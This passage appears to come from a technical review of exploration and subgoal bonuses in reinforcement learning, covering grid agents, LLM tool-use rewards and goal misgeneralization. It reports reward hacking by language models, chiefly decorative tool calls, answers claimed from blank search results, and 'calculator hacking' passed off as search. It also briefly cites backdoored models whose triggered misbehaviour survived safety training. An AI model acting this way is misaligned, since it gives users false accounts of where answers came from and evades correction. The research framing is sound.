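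The first test was a chain of six states. The agent starts in state 2, and the episode ends in state 1. Moving left always works, but trying to move right takes the agent left half the time. Ending the episode earns 1 if the agent has visited state 6, and 0.01 otherwise. Q-learning settled on going straight to state 1 for 0.01. With every state available as a subgoal, the hierarchical agent learned to choose states 4, 5 and 6, and averaged 0.13. An agent that always tried to move right until it had visited state 6 would average about 0.21.

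The second test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, with subgoals such as the key, the doors and the ladders. Kulkarni and colleagues first trained the controller on randomly chosen subgoals, then trained both levels together. The agent learned to fetch the key and open a door, and scored about 400 points per episode, while a standard deep Q-network scored 0. The agent needed a hand-built program to pick out candidate objects on the screen. The researchers say that to complete the game, the agent would need automatic object discovery, short-term memory and the ability to interrupt a subgoal, among other things.

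The meta-controller earns no reward for the subgoal itself, so it gains nothing by choosing an optional one that leads nowhere. But its discount applies once per choice of subgoal, however many steps the subgoal takes. In the corridor, choosing the goal immediately would be worth 1, and choosing the subgoal first would be worth 0.99, whether the detour took 6 steps or 600. A difference that small would be easy to miss in noisy estimates.

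The agent in *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) chooses among the subgoals it can currently attempt using a score that includes the expected task reward on the way to each one. After reaching the subgoal, it explores with a policy that receives both novelty bonuses and task reward.

### Subgoals that keep the task reward

The controller in h-DQN is indifferent to any task reward it gains or loses on the way to its subgoal. If the quickest route crosses a region where every step costs a point, it takes that route. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the task reward in the subgoal's objective and add a bonus only for where the option stops. An option that runs for K steps has the return

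R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹R_K + γᴷ⁻¹z(s_K)

where the R terms are ordinary task rewards and z is the stopping value of the final state:

z(s) = V(s) + (W − w) x(s)

V(s) is the agent's current estimate of the state's value for the task. The feature x(s) describes what the subgoal is about. For example, it might be 1 in a hallway and 0 elsewhere. w is the feature's weight in V, and W is a larger "bonus weight", normally one of the highest values w has taken. The option stops when z(s) is at least as high as the expected return from continuing. If W equalled w, there would be no bonus and the subgoal would repeat the main task.

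The example is a grid with two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room, and reaching the goal in the other gives a reward of 1. Between the start and the hallway is a region where each step gives a reward of −1. The best route goes around that region and reaches the goal on the 18th move, for a return of 0.99¹⁷, or 0.843.

In this grid every square has its own feature, so the stopping value is W in the hallway and V(s) elsewhere. When the options learned, all the value estimates were still zero. Sutton and colleagues compared four bonus weights:

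| Bonus weight W | What the learned option does |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Avoids the penalty region in the first room, and tends towards the goal in the second |
| 1 | Avoids the penalty region, and in the second room heads for the goal or back to the hallway, depending on which is closer |
| 10 | Behaves in an intermediate way |
| 100 | Takes the shortest path to the hallway, through the penalty region |

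Discounting explains the change. Suppose that crossing the region brings the agent to the hallway on the eighth move instead of the twelfth. The discounted bonus rises by about 0.04 when W is 1, far too little to outweigh a single penalty. When W is 100 it rises by 3.7, enough to outweigh three penalised steps. A large enough bonus therefore overrides the task reward.

The harm from the bonus is limited to the option's own behaviour because the agent decides separately whether to follow the option. For each option, the agent learns a model that predicts the task reward collected while following it and the state in which it stops. A planner then adds that reward to the discounted task value of the final state, leaving out the stopping bonus. In the corridor, an option that ended at the subgoal would lead to a return of 0.851, so the planner would choose the direct route, which returns 0.904.

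A poor option mainly wastes planning time. In the two-room grid, planning found the optimal policy with either a reward-respecting option or one that took the shortest path to the hallway. Compared with using single moves alone, the reward-respecting option made planning much faster, while the shortest-path option made it slower. Raising the bonus weight to 10 preserved much of the reward-respecting option's speed advantage. With a weight of 0.1, planning was fastest at the start but slow to finish.

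Sutton and colleagues repeated the comparison in a four-room grid where a move went in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time. Planning with four reward-respecting options, one for each hallway, was again the fastest. Planning with single moves alone eventually reached slightly higher value estimates, but estimation errors may explain the difference.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) trains its options without task reward, and the main network then uses task reward to value and choose among them. The paper argues that where task rewards are rare, methods that learn options from those rewards have no signal to learn from. This argument applies most clearly to options that learn only from task reward. A reward-respecting option can still learn from its stopping bonus, and where there is no task reward along the way, it takes the quickest route to the subgoal.

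Choosing the subgoals is harder. Sutton and colleagues advise using features whose importance to the task changes over time, because if a feature's value is fixed, the agent can learn it once and never needs to plan for it again. In their experiments, they chose the hallway subgoals by hand. They used small grids and learned options, learned models and planned one after another. They left neural networks and simultaneous learning to future work.

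### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What learns from the bonus | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading β | The task policy, for part of training | Choosing a schedule | The bonus fades before the agent finds the goal, or too late to unlearn a loop |
| EIPO | A mixed policy | A second policy and settings for α | The task policy is a poor guide to the best return |
| Learned bonus | The task policy | A second network and tuning | Task reward is absent or long delayed |
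| Two policies with shared experience | The exploring policy | Off-policy learning | The exploring policy never reaches the goal |
| Explore Options | The Explorers | One more learner per bonus | The Explorers are weak, or no task reward is known |
| h-DQN | The controller | A list of candidate subgoals | Routes to subgoals ignore penalties |
| Reward-respecting subtasks | The option | Models of every option | The features are unhelpful or W is too large |

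Fading the bonus is the easiest method to add to an existing agent and works with PPO, so it is a reasonable first choice when a designer can train the agent several times to find a schedule. A separate policy makes more sense when the bonus is unreliable or never fades, because the task policy doesn't depend on the bonus disappearing.

Training a separate task policy might not solve the problem with Metoyer's reset action. A task policy trained only on task reward would gain nothing by pressing the button, but an exploring policy that received the relief bonus could still fail as Metoyer's agents did, leaving the task policy few successes to learn from. Metoyer did not test a separate task policy.

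## Bonuses for intermediate steps in training language-model agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far and each new token is an action. An agent built on such a model can also write a request to a tool, such as a search engine, and the tool's output is then added to the text. The agent usually receives the task reward only at the end. For a maths problem, the reward might be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

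### Training on whole tasks

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that does without a network for estimating values. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and each response gets the advantage

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes every token in a response more likely if the response's advantage A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If two of eight responses are correct, each of those two gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the other six gets about −0.6.

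If all eight responses to a question are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens 92% of the time for a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when it penalizes a failed attempt, every step becomes less likely, including a well-chosen search.

Developers add bonuses for steps they expect to help, such as searching, citing a source or calling a tool. A step is an optional subgoal when the model can do the task without it, which depends on the question. For example, a model can name the capital of France from memory but may have to look up last week's football results.

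Developers can easily misjudge such bonuses when training with GRPO. It compares the total rewards of whole responses without discounting, so taking longer does not by itself reduce a response's reward. As in the corridor without discounting, any positive bonus for an unnecessary search makes searching optimal, unless the search lowers accuracy or the developer limits or penalises length.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel out the bonus coefficient. Suppose all eight responses are wrong, but two of them include a search that earns a bonus. Those two get an advantage of 1.7 and the others get −0.6, just as if the two had been correct. The result is practically the same whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.001. Metoyer suspected that normalisation had a similar effect in DoorKey.

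### Paying for tool use only when the answer is right

In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to judge which of two long answers to a question is better. Before deciding, the judge can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical research. It can also guess without searching, and a random guess is right half the time.

The training data consisted of about 27,000 pairs of answers. A language model wrote the better answer in each pair with a relevant document in front of it, and the worse answer without the document. The reward for a judgment is

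R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) · λ · R_tool

R_EM is 1 if the judge picks the better answer and 0 if it doesn't. R_tool scores whether the judge chose suitable tools, and λ is 0.5. The sign term is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong judgment gets no reward, however well the judge searched. The reward for a correct judgment is 1, plus up to 0.5 for tool use.

Hu and colleagues compared this reward with three alternatives:

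| Reward | Possible range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gated tool bonus, λ = 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 86.90% accuracy |
| Gated tool bonus, λ = 1 | 0 to 2 | 89.60% accuracy, not a significant difference |
| Correct judgment only | 0 to 1 | Shorter responses, little tool use and a noticeable drop in performance |
| Tool bonus without the gate | −0.5 to 1.5 | Too much searching, in training and in later tests |

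The comparison gives no accuracy figures for the last two rewards, so it shows how behaviour changed but not how the changes affected accuracy. In their main results, Hu and colleagues report 91.33% accuracy for the standard judge, also averaged over three new test sets. That figure differs from 86.90% by more than the doubled weight's score does, so the gap between the two gated versions means little.

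Suppose that choosing the right tool adds 0.5 to the reward. Without the gate, a judge that searches and then guesses at random earns 1.0 on average, more than the 0.9 earned by a judge that is right 90% of the time without searching. With the gate, the random guesser earns only 0.75. Some distortion remains, because a judge that searches and is right 61% of the time earns 0.915, still more than the judge that is right 90% of the time.

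The gate also withholds the bonus when the model has not yet succeeded, which is when an exploration bonus is most useful. This matters little for a judge with two options, because Hu and colleagues used groups of five, and a judge guessing at random gets all five wrong only 3% of the time. But on a task that the model solves once in 100 attempts, it would hardly ever receive a gated bonus.

The excessive searching resembles how agents in small environments collect a bonus repeatedly, but the ungated reward never exceeds 1.5, so the judge could not increase it without limit by searching more. Hu and colleagues think the likely cause was the relatively large reward the judge received for good tool choices when its judgment was wrong.

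### Tool calls that make no difference

A gate restricts the bonus to correct answers, but it does not ensure that the search contributed to them. A model that can answer correctly without searching can still collect the bonus by running a search and ignoring the results.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this kind of behaviour tool-call hacking. The agent makes properly formatted calls and gives answers that earn high reward, but its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. They studied agents that answer questions by searching the web, reading pages and consulting databases, and left out calculators and code because their errors are usually easy to see.

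Their main comparison was with DeepResearcher, an existing research agent whose reward has this form:

R = λ R_format + (1 − λ) R_answer

R_format rewards the layout of the response, including its tool calls, and R_answer rewards correctness. Ma and colleagues argue that such rewards mainly encourage agents to call tools rather than make use of them. However, the formula has no separate bonus for each call, so the experiment does not directly test such a bonus.

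They looked for tool-call hacking in three ways:

- **Variety of tools.** They tracked the entropy of the agent's tool choices, which is 1 when it uses all its tools equally and 0 when it uses only one. The entropy fell during training. After the researchers retrained DeepResearcher with a larger set of tools, 94.6% of its calls were web searches and 3.2% opened a page to read it. With three tools, that split has an entropy of about 0.22.
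- **Blank results.** They replaced the text that a tool returned with the single word "content". In the published example, DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information it wanted.
- **A useless tool.** They added a tool that was irrelevant to the task. DeepResearcher's score on one set of biomedical questions fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

The blank-result test is the most direct evidence, since an agent that relied on the search would have reacted when it failed. Ma and colleagues say they saw this behaviour consistently, but they give one example and no rate. A preference for web search is weaker evidence, because web search may have been the best tool for those questions. Still, the larger set of tools did not help much, as the retrained agent did worse than the original on five of seven question sets when graded by a language model.

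### Rewarding the use of evidence

To repair the problem, Ma and colleagues gave every search result an identification number. After each tool call, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if they were, cite the ones it will use. The new reward is the average of three parts:

- **Citation.** A step earns 1 if its verdict and citations are valid and consistent, and −1 otherwise. The score for a response is the average over its steps.
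- **Sensitivity to evidence.** The training program picks a step in which the agent called the results helpful, replaces the cited text with something irrelevant and measures how far the probability of "helpful" falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the agent had called the results unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise instead.
- **Answer.** Early in training, this part mostly rewards answers that the cited evidence supports. As the agent's accuracy improves, the weight shifts towards correctness.

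A response with an invalid format earns −1 in total.

The agent trained this way averaged 67.4 over the seven question sets, compared with 60.2 for DeepResearcher with the same tools. When its search results were blank, it marked them as unhelpful and tried another tool, and its biomedical score fell only from 45.6 to 43.9. The agent had first learned to imitate examples written by GPT-5, so the new rewards may not account for the whole improvement. But imitation alone gave an average of only 41.9.

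The repair itself adds a large bonus for tool use, which the agent receives even when its answer is wrong. Late in training, when the answer part of the reward depends almost entirely on correctness, a correct answer from memory earns about 0.33, while a wrong answer with valid citations and a sensitivity score of 0.7 earns about 0.57. The reward therefore encourages the agent to search even when it knows the answer. That may suit a research assistant whose users want sources, but it would waste time in an agent that should search only when necessary.

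The sensitivity test is also narrow, because it measures only whether the agent's verdict on the evidence changes. The agent could judge the evidence correctly and still answer from memory. The reward for supported answers discourages this early in training, but its weight falls later.

### Calculator hacking in ChatGPT

A deployed model has also misused a search tool. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In samples of real ChatGPT conversations, an automated grader found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4.

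OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes calculator hacking as reward hacking and reports that it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour the company measured in GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists what appears to be the same behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Neither document identifies what in the training caused it. A bonus for using the browser could explain it. The name in the system card suggests that a requirement to cite search results may have played a part.

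The behaviour was also hard to forecast. Before inspecting data from GPT-5.4's real use, Williams and colleagues had the model continue conversations users had held with GPT-5.2, and from these predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies. The true rate was 21 times higher, mainly because their test setup did not match the real one closely enough.

### Curiosity bonuses for reasoning models

Other bonuses reward unusual reasoning instead of tool calls. They are meant to keep a model from settling early on a few ways of solving problems, which is common when only correct answers are rewarded.

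Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried converting each response into a short code and counting how often each code had occurred. Most responses got the same code or a neighbouring one, so the counts could not be used to distinguish different lines of reasoning. Atari researchers had the opposite problem, because almost every video frame was new.

They then rewarded responses that the model itself considered improbable:

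bonus = −(average log-probability of the response's tokens)

The bonus is about 0.11 if the tokens have a typical probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if it is 0.5. A model could earn a high bonus by writing improbable nonsense, so Dai and colleagues capped the bonus at a fixed fraction of the size of the task reward. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and the cap is a quarter, then correct answers earn between 1 and 1.25 in total, and wrong ones between −1 and −0.75. Unusual correct answers earn the most, and confident mistakes the least. If wrong answers earned 0 instead of −1, their cap would also be 0, and the formula would work like Hu and colleagues' gate.

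Dai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on four sets of maths problems. They compared several ways of reducing the bonus during training. The last column shows the share of problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Bonus during training | Average accuracy | AIME 2024, any of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
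| None | 48.2% | 41.9% |
| Constant | 48.2% | 39.0% |
| Falls steadily | 48.7% | 40.4% |
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.7% | 44.9% |
| High at first, then drops abruptly | 50.6% | 48.5% |

The constant bonus produced no average gain, and on MATH, the easiest of the four sets, it lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 85.1%. The model's choices kept fluctuating. This fits the older finding that a persistent bonus can distort the final policy. Removing the bonus abruptly worked best, although removing it had hurt Forbes and colleagues' agents in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The results differ possibly because the language model could already solve many of the problems, so it had plenty of task reward to learn from without the bonus.

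The gains are modest. The best schedule raised average accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 2.5 percentage points, or less than one of the 30 problems per attempt. With the bonus, the model's confidence also remained a better guide to its accuracy. Without it, the model gradually became as confident in its incorrect responses as in its correct ones.

*Guided-RLVR* (2026) uses almost the opposite bonus. It rewards reasoning that makes the model more certain of its final answer, which it measures by removing the reasoning and recalculating the answer's probability. The bonus is at most 0.002 and applies only to maths problems. Even a bonus this small could determine what the model learns if a developer added it before GRPO's normalisation, because it would be the only difference in reward within a group of equally correct responses. The formula does not check whether the answer is right, so reasoning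 that makes the model more certain of a wrong answer can also earn the bonus.

### Longer and more varied answers

Counting can work for text if the count covers similar passages as well as identical ones. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a "coin flipping network" for this. Each time a piece of text occurs, the training program generates a random list of 1s and −1s, and the network learns to predict the list from the text. Because the lists are random, the network's best prediction is the average of all the lists generated for that text so far. After N occurrences, the average square of the numbers in that prediction is about 1/N, which indicates the count. Similar passages produce similar predictions, so they share a count.

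Zhang and colleagues add up the 1/N values for all the tokens in a response and then take the square root of the total. They avoid the simpler method of giving each token a bonus of 1/√N and adding up the bonuses, because it favours long responses. For 400 tokens that are all completely new, the simple sum is 400 and their bonus is 20. Doubling the length doubles the simple sum but raises their bonus by only 41%, so the incentive to write more is weaker but still present. Dai and colleagues' bonus is an average over tokens, so length alone does not increase it.

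The incentive resembles that of an "aliveness" bonus, but developers sometimes want it. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a limited bonus for uncertainty about the next token, with the stated aim of producing longer and deeper reasoning. Longer reasoning takes more compute, so any accuracy gain from such a bonus should be compared with the gain from allowing the original model more tokens.

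Zhang and colleagues also limit which tokens can earn a bonus. They keep only the highest-scoring tokens, discard any that aren't part of a group of several consecutive ones, and exclude irrelevant material, such as Python code in a maths problem where the model cannot run it. They report that their method produced more varied reasoning and better results than strong existing methods on maths problems and database queries.

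Even a model working without tools needs these filters, because it can produce its own distractions by writing text that is new but useless. It has no outside source of randomness like the noisy television, since, as Zhang and colleagues point out, adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) takes a similar precaution when rewarding improbable reasoning steps, adding a penalty to prevent a few extremely rare tokens from dominating the bonus.

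Other methods compare responses with one another. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) encourages variety between whole responses instead of between individual tokens. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes an optional bonus for responses whose internal representation differs from those of other responses to the same prompt, with a coefficient of 0.1. Unlike a bonus based on visit counts, this one does not fade with experience. The method rescales it to a standard spread, so the most unusual response receives a sizeable bonus even if all the responses are nearly alike.

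### Why potential-based bonuses need credit for each step

Potential-based shaping has no effect in the basic form of GRPO, even though it can reward an agent's progress over many steps without changing the best policy. Suppose a potential Φ scores how close a partly finished response is to a solution, and is zero once the response ends. Without discounting, the bonuses in each response add up to −Φ(prompt). Every response in the group starts from the same prompt, so the bonuses change each response's total reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group average removes this change.

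A potential can therefore help only if training credits each step separately, as PPO does with its value estimates. A search that raised Φ from 0.2 to 0.6 would then receive 0.4 immediately, even if the response later failed. The agent would still lose that 0.4 by the end of the response.

### Old failures and new ones

Some of these failures closely resemble failures in small environments. The judge trained only on correct judgments learned to guess without evidence, much as Kulkarni and colleagues' Q-learning agent learned to collect a reward of only 0.01. Both behaviours were easy ways to get reward, and in both cases a bonus for the harder steps helped.

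A program can confirm from the state of the grid that an agent in DoorKey has the key. It can also confirm that a language model ran a search, but whether the model used the results depends on its reasoning. Ma and colleagues had to alter the evidence to test whether tool calls were decorative, meaning that the model didn't use their results. Rewarding only the first visit or the first call prevents repetition, but the model can still earn the bonus with a decorative call.

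Unlike grid agents, language models also describe their actions to users. An observer can see a grid agent looping in a corridor, but a model that reports findings from a blank page, or passes off a calculation as a search, gives its user a false account of where the answer came from, even when the answer is correct.

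## Whether agents keep pursuing the subgoal once the bonus is gone

Removing a bonus changes the optimal policy immediately, but it changes the agent's behaviour only if training continues. In the corridor with the goal 10 steps away, looping at the subgoal is optimal when each visit earns 0.1. Without the bonus, the best policy is to walk straight to the goal. Most policies choose actions from what the agent observes, which usually does not include the reward, so without further training the agent will keep looping.

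It is easy to confuse the claim that pursuing the subgoal earns the most combined reward with the claim that the agent will pursue it even when it earns no reward and the task does not need it. A designer can check the first by calculation, without training an agent, but checking the second requires tests on the trained agent.

In Metoyer's DoorKey runs, some agents kept picking up the key even though solving the task would have given them more reward. The bonus stayed on throughout training, so those runs don't show whether the agents would have kept doing this after it was removed.

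### Keys and chests

An agent can keep pursuing a subgoal that never earned a bonus. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by touching it. Touching a chest while carrying a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Opening a chest earns a reward, but picking up a key does not.

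The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. After about 200 million steps of training, the researchers tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It needed only half the keys there, but it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the pictures in the corner of the screen that show which keys it is carrying. Its average return was much lower than in the training mazes, but the reported averages don't separate the effect of collecting extra keys from the effect of chasing the pictures.

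Nothing in training had discouraged the agent from collecting every key. Chests outnumbered keys, so the agent could use every key it found, and collecting every key led to the same actions as collecting only usable ones. Finding a scarce key also made a reward more likely, so the agent could learn to seek keys much as it would have with a bonus. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key collecting was also easier to learn, because the agent picked up keys more often than it earned rewards.

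Unlike the light switch in Singh and colleagues' playroom, which stayed useful after its bonus had faded, the surplus keys had no further use.

### Does the agent have a goal?

Langosco and colleagues call the behaviour goal misgeneralization. The agent still acts competently in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing something else. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or behaves aimlessly.

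To make the distinction precise, the researchers compare two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent seeks a particular goal and one in which it follows a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. On a 20-by-20 grid, the goal-seeking explanation was millions of times more probable for paths that led to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, while the fixed rule was more probable for paths that wandered at random. The researchers generated these paths themselves instead of taking them from trained agents, and the calculation requires too much computing power for large environments, so they have not established what the key-collecting agent was doing.

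A trained agent may not have a single goal. In CoinRun, a platform game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with a coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end. A PPO agent like theirs has one component that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward. The estimates were highest beside the end wall, and whether a coin was present made no noticeable difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it reached it, leaving the place with the highest estimate. Its actions therefore fitted the goal of moving right, while its estimates fitted the goal of being at the wall.

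### Training that prevents the habit

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the CoinRun failure by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

Agents needed more varied training in the keys-and-chests task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a version with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test mazes. They mixed some of the key-rich mazes into training. With ordinary training, agents kept collecting too many keys until about 10% of the training mazes were key-rich.

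Rare counterexamples have little effect because failing on them barely lowers the average return. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and 1% of the training mazes have surplus keys. An agent that fails completely in those mazes loses at most 0.01 on average. If training usually ends within 0.02 of the best possible return, it can produce such an agent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training mazes by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a maze and the agent's own return. If surplus keys distract the agent, mazes that contain them have high regret, so this method selects them more often and the agent gets more practice at ignoring the keys. They prove that if an agent's regret is below some small amount in the worst maze, the agent is also within that amount of optimal under any mixture of the same mazes.

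In practice, the program needs a value for the best possible return in each maze. When the researchers calculated it exactly, their most flexible method prevented the failure at every proportion of key-rich mazes they mixed in, down to 1 in 100,000. When they used the highest return the agent had achieved in each maze, the same method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. Chests are rare in key-rich mazes, so the agent seldom gets a high return there by chance, and the program's estimate of how much better it could do is too low.

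All these repairs change the original training, so they don't show how easily later training would remove the habit from an agent that already has it.

### Turner: reward shapes the agent but need not become its aim

An agent that wanted reward for its own sake would have no reason to pursue a subgoal that it knew was no longer rewarded. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training will not usually produce such agents. He counts an agent as wanting reward for its own sake if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. A note added in 2023 limits the argument to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world.

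In these methods, reward changes the network so that whatever led to a rewarded action becomes more likely to operate in similar situations. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose someone trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. Later learning what the button does gives the AI no reason to seize it, because the AI has been acting on thoughts about rubbish.

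Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward. Turner adds that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most human desires are for other things.

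Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputes this in the comments on the essay. He argues that once a system understands the world well, a policy such as "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to earn more than one that tries to complete the task, and training will favour it. Lukas Finnveden gives the example of an AI that learns from human ratings. The ratings will often differ slightly from any other aim the AI might have, so it can usually do a little better by predicting what the human will rate highly.

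The researcher Steve Byrnes replies that early in training the reward may match task completion closely, so the agent could come to want either. A capable agent that already wants to complete the task might then avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Christiano thinks limited exploration could produce this result only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. A bonus for an optional subgoal breaks that match by design, so by Christiano's argument it gives a sophisticated agent an extra incentive to track what earns reward.

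The scope of Turner's argument is also disputed. A later forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, links to an argument by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

### Ngo, Chan and Mindermann: rewarded subgoals may become goals

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider which goals highly capable future systems might pursue. Their main heuristic is that such systems are "more likely to learn goals which are more consistently correlated with reward". The correlation need not be perfect, because a policy could learn a goal with a few narrow exceptions.

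They give three ways in which an unwanted goal could acquire this correlation, and two of them apply directly to subgoals. If designers make the same mistake in their rewards across many tasks, training reinforces a goal that matches the mistake. For example, if developers added a bonus for calling a search tool to every task, a model could learn to value searching. A subgoal can also correlate with reward because it is useful. Many real tasks require resources, so a system might come to value acquiring them in general, as the maze agent seemed to value keys.

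The remaining possibility is that a policy becomes fixed on the feedback mechanism itself, for example on the number a supervisor records. Ngo and colleagues differ here from Turner, who expects reward to be at most a secondary motive, but they largely agree about subgoals, since Turner also expects agents to pursue things that used to accompany reward. In a comment on Turner's essay, Ngo described a similar change of mind but told Turner, "you've stated it far too strongly".

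An argument in Turner's essay also weakens Ngo and colleagues' heuristic. If an agent always puts rubbish away in a blue room, blue walls accompany every reward, but few people would expect the agent to end up wanting blue walls. Too many things correlate with reward for correlation alone to predict what an agent will want. A prediction also needs some account of which of them a network learns easily, and Langosco and colleagues attempt one by emphasising frequent, simple events.

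Ngo and colleagues also leave open how far existing networks have goals in their sense. To have such a goal, a network must choose actions by predicting whether they lead to outcomes it favours. They add that, on a strict reading, it must also pursue the outcome even when it isn't useful for anything else. The surplus keys were not useful for anything else, but the experiment does not establish that the agent was predicting outcomes.

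### What to expect when the bonus stops

These arguments imply different results for an agent whose bonus has ended:

| What the agent learned | No further training | Further training on the task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Habits tied to familiar situations | Repeats them in similar places | Loses them where they cost reward |
| The subgoal as a goal | Seeks the subgoal in new places too | Loses the goal if pursuing it costs reward during training |
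| Reward as a goal | Stops once it can tell that the subgoal no longer pays | Switches to whatever now pays |

Turner's account fits either of the first two rows. Ngo and colleagues' heuristic points mainly to the second but allows the third, and Christiano's argument implies the third for sophisticated systems. Small grid agents are a poor test of that argument because they probably have no concept of reward.

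How quickly further training removes a habit should depend on how much reward the agent loses by keeping it. When the bonus ends, the looping agent in the corridor earns nothing, which is less than its value estimate, so PPO makes looping less likely. The agent then still has to find the goal. An agent that merely makes a detour still reaches the goal, so it must sometimes skip the subgoal to learn that the direct route is slightly better. Collecting surplus keys can also lose the agent little reward. With the discount of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a 50-step detour reduces the value of the next chest by only about 5%.

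If a developer stops rewarding a language model for searching and rewards only correct answers, an unnecessary search that doesn't affect accuracy gets the same reward as no search, so training doesn't consistently discourage it.

### Evidence from changing the reward

There is little direct evidence on whether agents keep pursuing a subgoal after its bonus is withdrawn. The closest large experiment, reported in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), changed the whole task rather than just removing a bonus. Brown and Young used PPO to train agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. They trained each agent for 3 million steps on one object, then trained copies of it for another 3 million steps on other objects. To measure the agents' preferences, they put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one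 each agent reached first.

Agents kept the preferences they learned in the first stage of training. An agent trained to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. The same pattern held on average across 96 agents trained in two stages. Shape usually influenced later choices more than colour did.

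Brown and Young explain the persistence with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed level and then stops. Suppose that level is 2, and all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn. Training on the blue diamond gives "blue" and "diamond" a value of 1 each. Training on the red cross then gives "red" and "cross" 1 each without changing the old values. If the second goal is a red diamond instead, it already has a value of 1, so training adds only 0.5 to each of its features. "Diamond" rises to 1.5, while "red" reaches only half the value it would have had without the earlier training. The trained agents showed both effects.

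These runs are a weak test of whether training can remove a preference, because the old object was absent from the second-stage mazes, so the agents never lost reward by going to it. Brown and Young's equations imply that further training would have lowered the old object's value if it had stayed in the maze as a distraction. They also trained each agent only once, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

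Behaviour can also fade with its bonus. Pathak and colleagues' *Super Mario* agent and Forbes and colleagues' agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* lost useful behaviour this way, and they had little or no task reward to sustain it. Abruptly ending the curiosity bonus made Dai and colleagues' language model more accurate, but that gain doesn't show whether the model stopped favouring unusual reasoning.

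Further training can also come too late or fail. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent from Shah and colleagues' work that kept learning while it acted. It had learned to chop down trees, and it cut down every one before it could learn to leave some to regrow. In a later version of their paper, Ngo and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when the date indicated that the models were in use. In the largest models, this behaviour often survived safety training. Because the researchers trained the behaviour deliberately and tied it to a cue, it is only indirect evidence about subgoals that once earned a bonus.

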